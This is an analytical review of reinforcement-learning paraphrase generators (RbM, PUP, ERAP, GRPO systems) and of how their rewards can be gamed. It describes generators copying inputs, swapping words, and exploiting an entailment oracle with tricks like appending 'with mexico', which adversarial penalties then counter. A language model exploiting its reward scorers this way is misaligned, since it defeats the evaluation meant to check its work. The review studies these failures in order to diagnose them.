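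In practice, training may not reach the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms, including the one Garg and colleagues used, only approximate the penalised objective. They can also overshoot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small test at β = 0.02 with a very simple language model, in which each word depends only on the one before. Averaged over eight starting models, the trained model's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The closest model of the same type that the researchers found had a distance of 0.36. The trained models earned nearly the full reward, but their outputs varied very little.

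## Training evidence: a generator rewarded by a Quora classifier

A training run is needed to see how a generator responds to a reward, since formulas can only show what the reward favours. Li and colleagues' system, Reinforced by Matching (RbM), first trains a generator on human paraphrases, then continues training it with a paraphrase classifier's score as the reward. Their results are automatic scores, human ratings and a few sample outputs.

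### A generator that can copy words

RbM's generator is a pointer-generator, a pair of recurrent networks in which one reads the input and the other writes the output word by word. At each step it can either choose a word from a fixed vocabulary or copy one from the input. The probability that the next word is y is

p(y) = q × g(y) + (1 − q) × Σ αᵢ

Here g(y) is the probability of y under the vocabulary, and αᵢ is the network's attention weight on the i-th input word. The sum runs over the positions where the input word is y. The network recomputes q, the probability of using the vocabulary, at every step.

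Li and colleagues included copying because a paraphrase often has to repeat names. The vocabulary has only 5,000 words, so the generator can write rarer words only by copying them. Copying also makes it easy to reproduce the whole input, since the generator only has to keep q near 0 and move its attention one word to the right at each step. For a swap, its attention also has to jump from "from" to "Florida" and back.

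Pointer networks can learn to copy without any classifier reward. *Neural paraphrasing by automatically crawled and aligned sentence pairs* (2024) found that all its trained models were strongly biased towards reproducing the exact input, and noted that many inputs and target paraphrases were very similar. If RbM's finished generator copied a lot, it might have learned to do so from the human paraphrases, before reinforcement learning began.

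### A fixed evaluator and a moving one

The evaluator is DecAtt with position codes, which it needs to detect word order. Li and colleagues trained it in two ways. In RbM-SL (supervised learning), the evaluator learns from labelled paraphrases and non-paraphrases. It then stays fixed while the generator trains on its scores, so any swap that scores highly at the start of this training still scores highly at the end.

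RbM-IRL (inverse reinforcement learning) needs only paraphrases. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from examples of good behaviour, which here are the human references. For an input X with reference Y, the generator writes an output Ŷ, and the evaluator trains to reduce this loss:

max(0, 1 − ROUGE-L(Ŷ, Y) + M(X, Ŷ) − M(X, Y))

The loss is zero once the reference outscores the output by at least 1 − ROUGE-L, so the less an output overlaps with the reference, the further below it the output must score. The generator then trains on the updated evaluator's scores and writes new outputs, and the evaluator trains on those.

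The same output can therefore earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, because the evaluator has learned to score similar outputs below the references. This also ruled out using the average of past rewards as a baseline, since those rewards came from earlier versions of the evaluator.

The moving evaluator could in principle discourage copying, because if the generator starts to copy its inputs, the evaluator learns to score those copies below the references. Suppose the reference for "Flights from New York to Florida" is "Flights to Florida from NYC", and ROUGE-L is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output in the same order.

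| Output | ROUGE-L | How far the reference must lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights from New York to Florida (copy) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flights from Florida to New York (swap) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Please find me a plane to Florida, leaving from New York | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The loss lowers the scores of both the copy and the swap, which nothing in RbM-SL's second stage does. But it treats the third output, a good paraphrase, exactly like the copy, because it measures only how closely an output matches one reference. The evaluator also trains only on the generator's current outputs, so once the generator stops making an error, nothing keeps that error's score low.

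### Turning scores into updates

The classifier scores only complete sentences, so the basic method gives every word in an output the same credit. Li and colleagues use reward shaping to estimate a separate value for each word. After each word, the generator finishes the sentence four times at random, and the word's value is the average score of the four completions. If the output so far is "Flights from Florida" and the classifier scores completions such as "to New York" highly, the word "Florida" earns a high value even though it is where the meaning goes wrong.

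A second technique replaces the scores with ranks. For a batch of D outputs, the output with rank r (1 for the best) gets the reward

σ(δ₁ × (0.5 − r / D)) − 0.5

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). RbM-SL uses δ₁ = 12. In a batch of 80, the best output then gets 0.497, the 20th gets 0.453, the 40th gets 0, the 60th gets −0.453 and the last gets −0.498. A similar formula ranks the values within each sentence and adds a smaller adjustment, of at most about 0.12 in either direction.

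Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. If every output in a batch scores between 0.95 and 0.99, half still get zero or a negative reward, although the evaluator scores them all as very likely paraphrases. If copies and swaps tend to score slightly higher than free rewordings, ranking can turn this small advantage into a large difference in reward. The effect is weaker near the top, where the best output gets only 0.04 more than the 20th. Each batch also mixes different inputs, so a reworded question about Hadoop may lose reward because the generator returned another question in the batch unchanged.

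However, Li and colleagues also trained the generator on the human references during reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward of 0.1, to keep training stable. This pulls the generator steadily but fairly weakly towards human paraphrases.

RbM-IRL also uses a curriculum, which starts the evaluator on easy examples. It ranks the human pairs in a batch by the edit distance between input and reference, and gives a pair with rank r out of K this chance of being used:

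σ(δ₃ × (0.5 − r / K))

The evaluator first learns from changes like "what's" to "what is", and later from changes like "how can I" to "what is the best way to". Li and colleagues write that every pair ends up with about a 50% chance, but they report lowering δ₃ only from 15 to 8. At 8, the formula gives the least reworded pair in a batch a 98% chance and the most reworded pair 2%.

The curriculum weakens RbM-IRL's protection against copying because it favours pairs whose reference is almost the same as the input. For these pairs, a copy of the input has a ROUGE-L close to 1, so training hardly requires the evaluator to score it below the reference. The curriculum was still necessary, since without it RbM-IRL did only about as well as a generator rewarded by ROUGE.

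### Data and automatic scores

Li and colleagues split QQP in two ways and also used a corpus of pairs of tweets that link to the same web address. Quora-I splits the data by pair, so a question in the test set may also occur in a training pair. Quora-II splits it by question to prevent this and has half as many training pairs.

| Dataset | Generator training pairs | Generator test pairs | Evaluator paraphrases | Evaluator non-paraphrases |
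| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quora-I | 100,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Quora-II | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Twitter | 110,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The last two columns apply only to RbM-SL. Its evaluator classified 87% of Quora pairs correctly, but that test used pairs written by people, not by the generator. In the PAWS experiments, a DecAtt model without position codes had 87.8% accuracy on QQP but still didn't distinguish swaps from paraphrases.

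The most useful baseline is RL-ROUGE, which uses the same generator but rewards it with ROUGE-2, a measure of the overlap in two-word sequences between the output and the reference.

| Model | Quora-I, ROUGE-2 | Quora-I, BLEU | Quora-II, ROUGE-2 | Quora-II, BLEU | Twitter, ROUGE-2 | Twitter, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointer-generator, no reward | 36.07 | 40.55 | 25.16 | 30.01 | 21.22 | 40.37 |
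| RL-ROUGE | 37.33 | 41.83 | 27.50 | 32.54 | 22.99 | 42.73 |
| RbM-SL | 38.11 | 43.54 | 31.09 | 35.81 | 24.23 | 44.67 |
| RbM-IRL | 37.72 | 43.09 | 29.90 | 34.79 | 24.73 | 45.74 |

Both versions of RbM beat RL-ROUGE on every measure, including ROUGE-2, which RL-ROUGE was trained to raise. But the methods differ in more than their rewards. RbM uses rank-based rescaling. RbM-SL's lead was smaller without it, though adding it to RL-ROUGE brought no gain. RbM-SL's evaluator also learned from labelled non-paraphrases that RL-ROUGE never used.

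### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

During imitation learning, a generator predicts each word from the reference's earlier words. In use, it predicts from its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to more. Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch by training the generator on its own sentences. Some of RbM's gain might therefore come from this change in training rather than from the classifier's reward.

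Du and Ji (2019), in *An Empirical Comparison on Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Paraphrase Generation*, compared the two methods on the same type of pointer-generator. For reinforcement learning, they used REINFORCE. The reward was an output's ROUGE-2 score against the reference, minus the average score of four sampled outputs. For imitation learning, they used DAgger, which needs no reward. It gives the generator a mixture of the reference's earlier words and the generator's own, but always treats the reference's next word as correct.

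On Quora, the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEU was 56.14 after ordinary training. REINFORCE with a ROUGE reward raised it by 0.18, and the best version of DAgger raised it by 1.88. On Twitter the gains were 0.14 and 0.52, respectively. Training the generator on its own words, as DAgger does, therefore helped more than the ROUGE reward did.

These experiments used no classifier, so they don't show how well a classifier reward works. But they suggest that some of RbM's improvement over the plain pointer-generator (2.5 points on the same average for RbM-SL) might be possible without any reward. Training a generator on its own outputs can't explain RbM's lead over RL-ROUGE, since both methods do this.

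The comparison also shows that automatic scores from different papers are hard to compare. Du and Ji followed the Quora-I split sizes, and their pointer-generator scored 56.1 before any reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' pointer-generator scored 46.2, and RbM-SL scored 48.7. Du and Ji suspect that their scores are higher because they checked the model against validation data during training. The gap between the two pointer-generators is about four times RbM-SL's gain over its own baseline.

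### Human ratings

The human ratings are better evidence for RbM. Li and colleagues had seven assessors rate the outputs for 300 test inputs on relevance and fluency, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Two assessors rated each output, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues collected no human ratings for Twitter.

| Model | Relevance, Quora-I | Relevance, Quora-II | Fluency, Quora-I | Fluency, Quora-II |
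| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointer-generator | 3.23 | 2.34 | 4.55 | 2.96 |
| RL-ROUGE | 3.56 | 2.58 | 4.61 | 3.14 |
| RbM-SL | 4.08 | 3.20 | 4.67 | 3.48 |
| RbM-IRL | 4.07 | 2.80 | 4.69 | 3.53 |
| Human reference | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.95 | 4.90 |

RbM-SL closes nearly half of the relevance gap between RL-ROUGE and the references on Quora-I, and about 30% on Quora-II. Its gains over the baselines are statistically significant, and they would be unlikely if the generator had mostly produced gibberish that its evaluator scored highly.

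Under the rating guidelines, assessors were to imagine that they had posted the original question and judge how helpful an answer to the paraphrase would be. A relevance score of 5 meant exactly the same meaning, 4 meant that minor content was missing, and 3 meant a serious loss of information. Neither the relevance scale nor the fluency scale measured whether the output differed from the input, so an exact copy should get 5 for relevance and the same fluency score as the original question.

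A copy would even score higher than the human references, which averaged 4.69, probably because some Quora duplicates differ slightly in meaning. Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, give the same reason for not treating Quora's duplicates as a human standard of paraphrasing.

Swaps are different, because an answer about flights to New York would hardly help an assessor who wanted to fly to Florida. The guidelines describe lower scores mainly in terms of missing content, and a swap has all the words of the original, so it's unclear how harshly assessors would have marked one. Even if they gave every swap a 2 and everything else a 5, up to 31% of the outputs could have been swaps with an average of 4.08. That is an upper limit, since many of RbM's outputs lost marks for other reasons. But 3 swaps in 300 outputs would lower the average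 by only 0.03, which is too little to notice in the table.

### Outputs that changed the meaning

Li and colleagues print each model's outputs for five Quora-II questions. One input is "what can i do to make $ 2000 in one week ?" RbM-IRL turned it into "how can i make 2000 rupee a week ?", which changes the amount to a much smaller sum. Li and colleagues nevertheless list this question among those on which RbM does better than the other models. The output contains seven of the nine tokens in the reference, "how do i make $ 2000 a week ?", counting the dollar sign and question mark. A word-overlap measure would therefore give it a good score, even though one of the two missing tokens is the dollar sign.

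The classifier reward probably didn't cause this error, because RL-ROUGE also wrote about rupees ("how can i make a 2000 rupee website ?"). Both generators may have learned from the Quora questions in their training data to associate large sums with rupees. Training with the reward didn't remove the error from RbM-IRL, though. RbM-SL kept the dollars and added "what are some tips ?"

In the other examples, the meaning also changes. For a question about the difference between a scripting language, a programming language and a network protocol, each version of RbM left out one of the three. (The human reference leaves out the network protocol too.) Both versions changed "where we go after death ?" to "where can i go after death ?", which turns a question about everyone into one about the speaker. RbM-IRL changed "which books can change your life ?" to "which is the one thing should change my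 life ?"

None of RbM's ten printed outputs copies its input exactly or only reorders the input's words. Their errors come from replacing or dropping words, which PAWS hardly tests. Ten outputs chosen by the system's developers can't show how often any kind of error occurs, but they show that the finished generators sometimes changed the meaning.

### Returning the input unchanged

In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) tested parroting, which returns every input unchanged, and compared its scores with the best published ones. On Quora, parroting had a BLEU score of 41.59, against 43.54 for RbM-SL. On Twitter, it had 65.26, against 45.74 for RbM-IRL. Its METEOR scores were higher than RbM's on both datasets, at 38.60 against 32.84 on Quora and 41.73 against 20.18 on Twitter.

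The result holds even when the input is truncated. On Twitter, Mao and Lee could cut off the first 42% of each sentence and still beat the BLEU score of RbM, a trained paraphraser, so BLEU is not measuring paraphrase quality.

Three differences make the exact numbers hard to compare:

- **Test sets.** Li and colleagues didn't publish theirs, so Mao and Lee scored parroting on all of the paraphrase data.
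- **References.** Parroting got credit for matching any available reference. About 64% of the Quora questions have only one, but some tweets have dozens, and scores tend to rise with the first few additional references. How many references RbM's outputs could match is unclear.
- **BLEU settings.** Li and colleagues counted only single words and two-word sequences. BLEU usually goes up to four words, which gives lower scores because longer sequences match less often. Mao and Lee don't say which version they used. If it was the usual one, parroting would score above 41.59 under RbM's settings, and perhaps above 43.54.

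On Quora, the choice of test questions probably matters least. Mao and Lee scored parroting on 1,200 random samples of several thousand questions. Its BLEU averaged 41.57 and never exceeded 43.12, so RbM-SL's 43.54 on Quora-I is just above that maximum. But RbM-SL scored only 35.81 on the harder Quora-II. Parroting involves no training, so Quora-II's smaller training set wouldn't hurt it, and it would probably outscore RbM-SL there by several points.

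The Twitter results are less clear, because parroting averaged 74.97 BLEU on random test sets, almost ten points above its score on the full dataset. Random samples from the same data should average about the same as the whole, so these samples probably came from a different part of the corpus, perhaps the human-labelled part used for RbM's test set.

Later studies avoid these problems by scoring copies and trained models on the same questions. *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021) found a BLEU of 32.61 for copying on QQP and no more than 24.5 for any trained model it compared. Niu and colleagues found 30.4 for copying and 22.3 for the best trained model they ran themselves. Neither study tested RbM, but both confirm that copying is hard to beat on Quora by this measure. Scores for copying Quora questions ranged from 30.4 to 41.59 depending on the set-up,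 and this 11-point range is much larger than the 2-point gap between RbM-SL and parroting.

Niu and colleagues also checked how often BLEU matched human judgments of which of two paraphrases was better. On the pairs where both annotators agreed, BLEU matched their choice 45.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. RbM's higher BLEU score therefore adds little evidence beyond the human ratings.

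RL-ROUGE also has an incentive to copy. In the comparison by Niu and colleagues, copying the input scored 41.7 ROUGE-2, while the trained models scored at most 35.1. A generator that can't predict the reference may do best under a ROUGE reward by staying close to the input. RL-ROUGE is a poor control for copying because the ROUGE and classifier rewards may both encourage it.

### Could RbM have been copying?

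Mao and Lee say their result may mean that paraphrase models are themselves parroting, or that BLEU and METEOR are unsuitable for judging them. The metrics are plainly unsuitable, but that doesn't establish that the models are parroting, because two methods can get similar scores with quite different outputs.

RbM didn't copy every input. If it had, its relevance score would have been close to 5, not 4.08, and its Twitter scores would have been near the parrot's instead of far below them. If copies got 5 and all other outputs got at least 1, copies made up at most 77% of RbM-SL's rated outputs on Quora-I and at most 55% on Quora-II.

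Those limits still allow a lot of copying. If a random 48% of the plain pointer-generator's outputs on Quora-I were replaced with exact copies of the input, average relevance would rise from 3.23 to 4.08, matching RbM-SL's, without any of the paraphrases getting better. On Quora-II, replacing 32% would be enough to match RbM-SL's relevance. If the copies were as fluent as the references, fluency would be 4.74 on Quora-I and 3.59 on Quora-II, slightly above RbM-SL's 4.67 and 3.48.

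This is a calculation, not a finding about RbM. The printed examples are weak evidence against a 32% copy rate for RbM-SL on Quora-II, since none of its five is a copy. At that rate, five random examples would include no copies about 14% of the time, and these five weren't random.

*Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* reports the BLEU between each model's outputs and its own inputs, which is 100 for an exact copy, along with human judgments of which of two outputs differed more from the original. Of the four models that people compared, the one that kept the meaning best also changed the wording least. RbM-SL's high relevance could have come with the same drawback, and a simple count of the words its outputs shared with its inputs would have shown whether it did.

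Counting swaps would take a little more work, because someone would have to find the outputs that have the same words as the input in a different order and then check whether the meaning had changed. Doing both counts before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the classifier reward had made either problem worse. Li and colleagues report neither count. Their experiment supports the claim that a Quora classifier's reward led to paraphrases that human raters found more relevant, but it doesn't show how much of that gain came from copying or how often the generator swapped words.

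## Ablation evidence: rewards that penalise copying

A reward for meaning alone favours copying, so several systems from 2020 onwards added a separate reward for new wording. Some of their developers also trained versions with parts of the reward removed, which is the most direct way to see how each part affects the generator.

Four systems are relevant here. PUP, from *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns without paraphrase pairs. ERAP, by Sancheti and colleagues, lets the user choose whether the output is equivalent to the input, more general or more specific. *A Learning-Exploring Method to Generate Diverse Paraphrases with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adds three rewards to a pointer-generator like RbM's. Garg and colleagues' system rewords customer-service replies.

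| System | What scores the meaning | Type of scorer | What earns the reward for new wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUP | Cosine between sentence vectors | Embedding similarity | Few one- and two-word sequences from the input |
| Liu and colleagues | Best matches between word vectors | Embedding similarity | Few words from the input |
| Garg and colleagues | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Low BLEU with the original reply |
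| ERAP | Entailment in both directions, and MoverScore | Entailment classifier and embedding similarity | Low BLEU with the input |

None of these scorers is a paraphrase classifier trained on Quora's labels. The results on copying should still apply fairly well to such a classifier, because these scorers also give copies high scores. The results on swaps apply less well, because they depend on how each scorer treats word order.

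### PUP's similarity band

PUP's reward is a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1:

R = 0.4 × similarity + 0.3 × fluency + 0.3 × diversity

Similarity is the cosine between two sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Fluency comes from a classifier that judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Diversity is 1 minus the BLEU overlap between output and input, averaged over single words and two-word sequences. Siddique and colleagues then apply three rules:

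- similarity counts as 0 unless it lies between 0.3 and 0.98;
- fluency counts as 0 if it is below 0.3;
- diversity counts as 0 unless similarity and fluency both reach 0.3.

An exact copy has a cosine of 1, so it gets no similarity reward. It also gets no diversity reward, but it can still get up to 0.3 for fluency. The third rule stops the generator from getting a diversity reward for random words.

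A trivial edit with a cosine of 0.97 falls below the upper limit of 0.98, so it keeps its full similarity score and only the diversity term discourages it. If BLEU is taken as the share of the output's words or two-word sequences that also occur in the input, the diversity scores for the flights example are as follows.

| Output | New words | New two-word sequences | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
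| Flights from New York to Florida (copy) | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Flights from New York City to Florida (trivial edit) | 14% | 33% | 0.24 |
| Flights from Florida to New York (swap) | 0% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Flights to Florida from NYC (good paraphrase) | 20% | 75% | 0.48 |

The swap contains no new words but gets a higher diversity reward than the trivial edit, because exchanging the cities breaks up three of the five two-word sequences.

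### Would a swap pass the band?

That depends on how the encoder handles word order. PUP uses a deep averaging network, which averages vectors for the parts of a sentence and passes the average through further layers. If the average covered only single words, the swap would have the same vector as the input, so its cosine would be 1 and the band would reject it along with the copy.

Such encoders can also average vectors for pairs of neighbouring words, which preserves a little information about order. The swap would then share all six words and two of the five pairs with the input, or 8 of 11 vectors. If the 11 vectors for each sentence were equally long and orthogonal, the cosine of the averages would be 0.73. In practice it would probably be higher, since "to Florida" and "from Florida" should have similar vectors, and the later layers could change it further. A swap could easily fall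 somewhat below 0.98, inside the band. The band therefore excludes swaps most reliably when the encoder ignores word order completely, and an encoder that captures a little word order can let them through.

A swap inside the band with a similarity of 0.97 and a fluency of 0.95 would receive a reward of 0.76, while a copy with the same fluency would receive 0.29. If the change of meaning led an encoder to score the swap at 0.5, the swap's reward would fall only to 0.58, still twice the copy's, because the band's lower limit is 0.3.

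Siddique and colleagues report that the trained generator's outputs on Quora averaged 0.81 for similarity, 0.95 for fluency and 0.53 for diversity, which gives a reward of 0.77. The swap would earn about the same reward, so training would favour it mainly on inputs for which the generator couldn't find a good rewording.

### What PUP's results show

Before reinforcement learning, PUP's starting model averaged 0.47 for similarity, 0.72 for fluency and 0.31 for diversity. All three scores rose during training, so the generator did not improve one by worsening another. But it was trained to raise these scores, so human ratings are better evidence. On 300 Quora outputs, raters gave PUP 4.09 out of 5 for similarity, 4.42 for fluency and 3.27 for diversity. The best earlier unsupervised system in the comparison, UPSA, got 3.89, 4.35 and 2.96. The diversity rating covers changed wording, which the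 RbM ratings did not, so a generator that mostly copied would have scored badly on it.

The five outputs that Siddique and colleagues print contain no swaps. The change of meaning they mark is the addition of "main" when "what are the reasons of war" became "what is the main reason for war". As with RbM, the average ratings can't show how common swaps were.

PUP's ablation removes stages of training but leaves the reward unchanged. The reward stayed low without a pretrained starting model, and training went off course without a gradual handover from that model's words to the generator's own. PUP shows that a generator can score well under this kind of reward, but not that the band prevented copying, because no version ran without the band or the diversity term.

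### Taking ERAP's reward apart

ERAP provides a better test. Its main scorer, which Sancheti and colleagues call the oracle, runs an entailment classifier on the input and output in both directions. If each entails the other, they are equivalent. If only the input entails the output, the output is more general, and if only the output entails the input, it is more specific. The reward for a complete output is

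0.4 × (consistency − penalty) + 0.4 × similarity + 0.2 × diversity

Consistency is the oracle's probability for the relation the user requested. Similarity is MoverScore, which measures how far the word vectors of one sentence have to move to match those of the other. Diversity is 1 minus the BLEU between output and input. The penalty comes from a second classifier, the adversary. If similarity falls outside the range from 0.3 to 0.98, every part of the reward is 0, so an exact copy gets no reward.

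The table gives results on picture and video captions as Sancheti and colleagues added these parts one by one. Consistency is now the percentage of outputs to which the oracle assigned the requested relation.

| Reward | BLEU with the reference | Diversity | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (pretrained generator) | 17.20 | 74.25 | 65.53 |
| Consistency | 24.82 | 58.55 | 96.75 |
| Consistency and similarity | 39.78 | 42.05 | 94.72 |
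| Consistency, similarity and diversity | 21.68 | 68.41 | 93.60 |
| All of these and the adversary | 28.20 | 59.35 | 68.61 |
| Human references | – | 48.58 | 81.55 |

When the generator was rewarded only for consistency, the oracle hardly ever rejected its sentences. The oracle accepted human references less often, at 81.55%. People had already labelled the relation for each reference, so this figure is also the oracle's accuracy, and the oracle wrongly rejected nearly a fifth of the correct answers.

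Given the input "a shirtless man is escorting a horse that is pulling a carriage along a ..." and a request for something more general, the generator wrote "a shirtless man escorts it." This drops most of the content, but the oracle isn't clearly wrong, because the new sentence follows from the original. As with copying, the reward left out part of what makes a good paraphrase.

Adding the similarity reward kept more of the content but led to copying. Diversity fell from 58.55 to 42.05, below the references' 48.58. For the same input, the generator now wrote only the first seven words, "a shirtless man is escorting a horse". A band meant for complete copies can miss this form of copying.

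Adding the diversity reward raised diversity to 68.41. The horse sentence became "a shirtless man escorts a horse", which leaves out as much as before. Changing "is escorting" to "escorts" was enough to get a very high diversity reward, because no four-word sequence from the input remained and BLEU was therefore very low.

### "With mexico"

The generator also used tricks when asked for a more specific sentence. It changed "four girls are doing backbends and playing outdoors" to "four girls do backbends and play outside with mexico", and in another caption it described a man as "a desert man". The oracle's judgement is again defensible. The meaning of "with mexico" is unclear, but the girls are still playing outside, so the output entails the input and adds something to it.

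These tricks work on almost any input, so they can be detected from the output alone. The adversary is a classifier trained to predict the oracle's verdict without seeing the input. If the oracle judges many outputs ending in "with mexico" to be more specific, the adversary learns to predict "more specific" whenever those words appear. When its prediction matches the requested relation, the reward subtracts the probability it gave to that relation. If the oracle gives the trick 0.95 and the adversary gives it 0.90, the difference is only 0.05. A genuine addition that the oracle scores at 0.85 and the adversary at 0.40 leaves 0.45. The adversary keeps training on the generator's new outputs, so it can adapt when the generator finds another trick.

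With the adversary, the generator writes that the girls "do backbends and play games outside", a sensible addition. But consistency fell from 93.60% to 68.61%, only three points above the pretrained generator, so much of the earlier gain may have come from tricks. The adversary may also have penalised correct outputs, since a short sentence is often a correct answer when the task asks for something more general.

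It would not help much against swaps, because "Flights from Florida to New York" is an ordinary phrase, and nothing in it shows that the input had the cities the other way round.

### Two figures for ERAP's diversity

Sancheti and colleagues report the full system's diversity as 59.35 in their main results and as 40.65 in the ablation. These add up to exactly 100, so one is probably the BLEU between output and input rather than 1 minus that BLEU.

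The paper's iBLEU scores show that the full system's diversity is 59.35, not 40.65. iBLEU rewards overlap with the reference and penalises overlap with the input. The paper's figures for exact copies fit weights of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively: 0.8 × 51.42 − 0.2 × 100 = 21.14. For the full system, a diversity of 59.35 means an overlap with the input of 40.65, which gives 0.8 × 28.20 − 0.2 × 40.65 = 14.43, the iBLEU printed in both tables. A diversity of 40.65 would give 10.69.

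So 59.35 is almost certainly right, and the table above uses it. If 40.65 were right, the full system would have stayed closer to its input than the version without a diversity reward.

The same calculation shows how little iBLEU penalises copying. Exact copies score 21.14, well above ERAP's 14.43.

### What people thought of ERAP's outputs

People rated 25 outputs from each of eight systems, including the pretrained generator and the full ERAP but none of the partial versions. Average similarity to the input fell from 4.67 for the pretrained generator to 3.95 for ERAP, while diversity hardly changed (2.60 and 2.68). Some of this loss was intended, because 14 of the 25 requests were for a more general or more specific sentence. ERAP produced the requested relation in 16 cases and the pretrained generator in 12, a difference too small to conclude much from.

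The ratings also cast doubt on BLEU as a measure of new wording. The pretrained generator had the highest diversity in the ablation (74.25), but raters gave it only 2.60 out of 5. A generator trained on caption pairs without a reward had lower diversity (51.42) but a higher rating (3.10). Sancheti and colleagues call the contrast striking. A reward based on BLEU may therefore encourage changes that people barely notice.

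ERAP's diversity reward may also encourage swaps. If it counts sequences of up to four words, as ERAP's evaluation does, "Flights from Florida to New York" gets almost the full reward, because it shares no three- or four-word sequence with the input. The oracle is then the main defence. Its training data included the HANS challenge set, so it may well reject more swaps than a classifier trained only on QQP, though Sancheti and colleagues don't test this. ERAP's results are good evidence that a generator can technically pass a classifier's test with poor paraphrases, but they don't show a generator exploiting a classifier's mistakes about word order.

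Copying every input gave a consistency of 45.98%, which matches the share of test items that asked for an equivalent sentence (1,386 of 3,014). The oracle must therefore have judged essentially all the copies equivalent, as expected.

### Rewards that ignore word order

The system of Liu and colleagues is closer to RbM, with the same kind of generator and Quora data with the same split sizes. Liu and colleagues also report how much the outputs overlap with their inputs, which the RbM paper doesn't. Their similarity reward pairs each word in either sentence with the word in the other whose vector is closest, then averages the cosines, giving the two sentences equal weight. A second reward is the output's ROUGE score with the reference, and a third is the negative of its ROUGE score with the input.

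The table gives the share of single words that outputs have in common with their inputs, measured by BLEU. Every version also trains on human paraphrases.

| Reward | Quora | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.91 | 52.87 |
| ROUGE with the reference | 70.54 | 57.16 |
| Word-vector similarity | 71.06 | 49.19 |
| Low ROUGE with the input | 66.63 | 46.39 |
| All three | 67.60 | 53.21 |

On Quora, a reward for similarity alone increased the generator's word overlap with the input, as the theory predicts, but only by about three points. On Twitter, it reduced overlap by nearly four points, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Rewarding ROUGE with the reference increased overlap with the input on both datasets, which supports the suspicion that the ROUGE reward also encouraged copying in the RL-ROUGE baseline of the RbM experiments. With all three rewards, overlap returned to about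 its starting level. The penalty for reusing words seems to have offset the other rewards' encouragement to copy without making the outputs more varied than before.

These changes are small and appear to come from single training runs, so they don't establish how a classifier reward would behave. But they suggest that a meaning reward need not make the generator collapse into copying if it keeps learning from human paraphrases, as RbM's did.

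None of the three rewards takes word order into account. Liu and colleagues use the single-word version of ROUGE, and if each word has one fixed vector, the best match for "Florida" is the same wherever it appears. A swap therefore gets the same total reward as a copy. Only the training on human paraphrases encourages the generator to put words in the right order. The overlap penalty lowers the scores of copies and swaps equally, whereas the two- and four-word versions in PUP and ERAP penalise copies more than swaps.

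One printed output does exchange two parts of its input. The question asks whether it is better for population growth to happen "in & developing countries or in developed countries". The generator's version ends "in developed countries or in develing countries". The meaning survives because the two sides of "or" can trade places. (The rest of the output is less successful, with a population that is "going to take at high frequency".)

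### Copying from somewhere else

Garg and colleagues average four scores, and their results before and after reinforcement learning show which ones the generator raised.

| Score | Before | After | Human rating before | Human rating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore (similarity) | 0.732 | 0.671 | 3.55 | 3.74 |
| Fit with the conversation | 0.731 | 0.726 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| Diversity | 0.560 | 0.742 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
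| Fluency | 0.867 | 0.873 | 4.60 | 4.44 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.753 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

The average rose only because diversity rose. Similarity, measured by BERTScore, fell. This suggests that the generator gave up some meaning for new wording, but the raters, who scored 200 samples, saw no loss of meaning and, if anything, a slight improvement. Shen and colleagues found that BERTScore tends to be lower for sentences simply because they are reworded, so the drop may be a fault of the metric.

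The second score, which Garg and colleagues call "textual entailment", comes from an embedding model trained to match conversations with the replies that followed them, not from an entailment classifier. A reply can fit a conversation well without meaning the same as the original reply.

Their printed example shows a gap in the diversity score. The agent's reply was "I can transfer the chat to our senior escallation desk, shall I transfer?." After reinforcement learning, the generator wrote "Should I transfer the chat to our senior management team?" It had changed one word of a message the agent sent earlier in the same conversation, "shall i transfer the chat to our senior management team?" The diversity score compares the output only with the reply it is meant to reword, so it doesn't penalise copying from elsewhere in the conversation. The generator already copied this message before reinforcement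 learning, so the reward didn't cause the copying in this example, but it didn't prevent it either.

### Training runs from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly start from a large language model and train it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO therefore compares a copy directly with other outputs for the same sentence, whereas RbM ranked outputs for different inputs against each other.

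A similarity reward can still push a modern model towards copying. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite sentences so that they were harder for programs to translate. Part of the reward was the embedding similarity between the rewrite and the original. At first this part kept rising as the cosine approached 1, and the model made only minimal edits. They replaced it with a fixed bonus for any cosine of at least 0.70 and a fixed penalty below that, so a near-copy no longer earned more than a free rewording. They report the near-copying directly but give no figures for the effect of the change.

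Zogaj and colleagues' fix removes the incentive to copy without penalising copies. It would also accept most word swaps, since a sentence with all the same words can easily reach 0.70. The generator later learned a different shortcut. After 2,000 training steps, the most frequent word pair in its outputs was "go to", with 30 occurrences. By step 3,500 it was "high high", with 1,965, so they kept the earlier version of the model.

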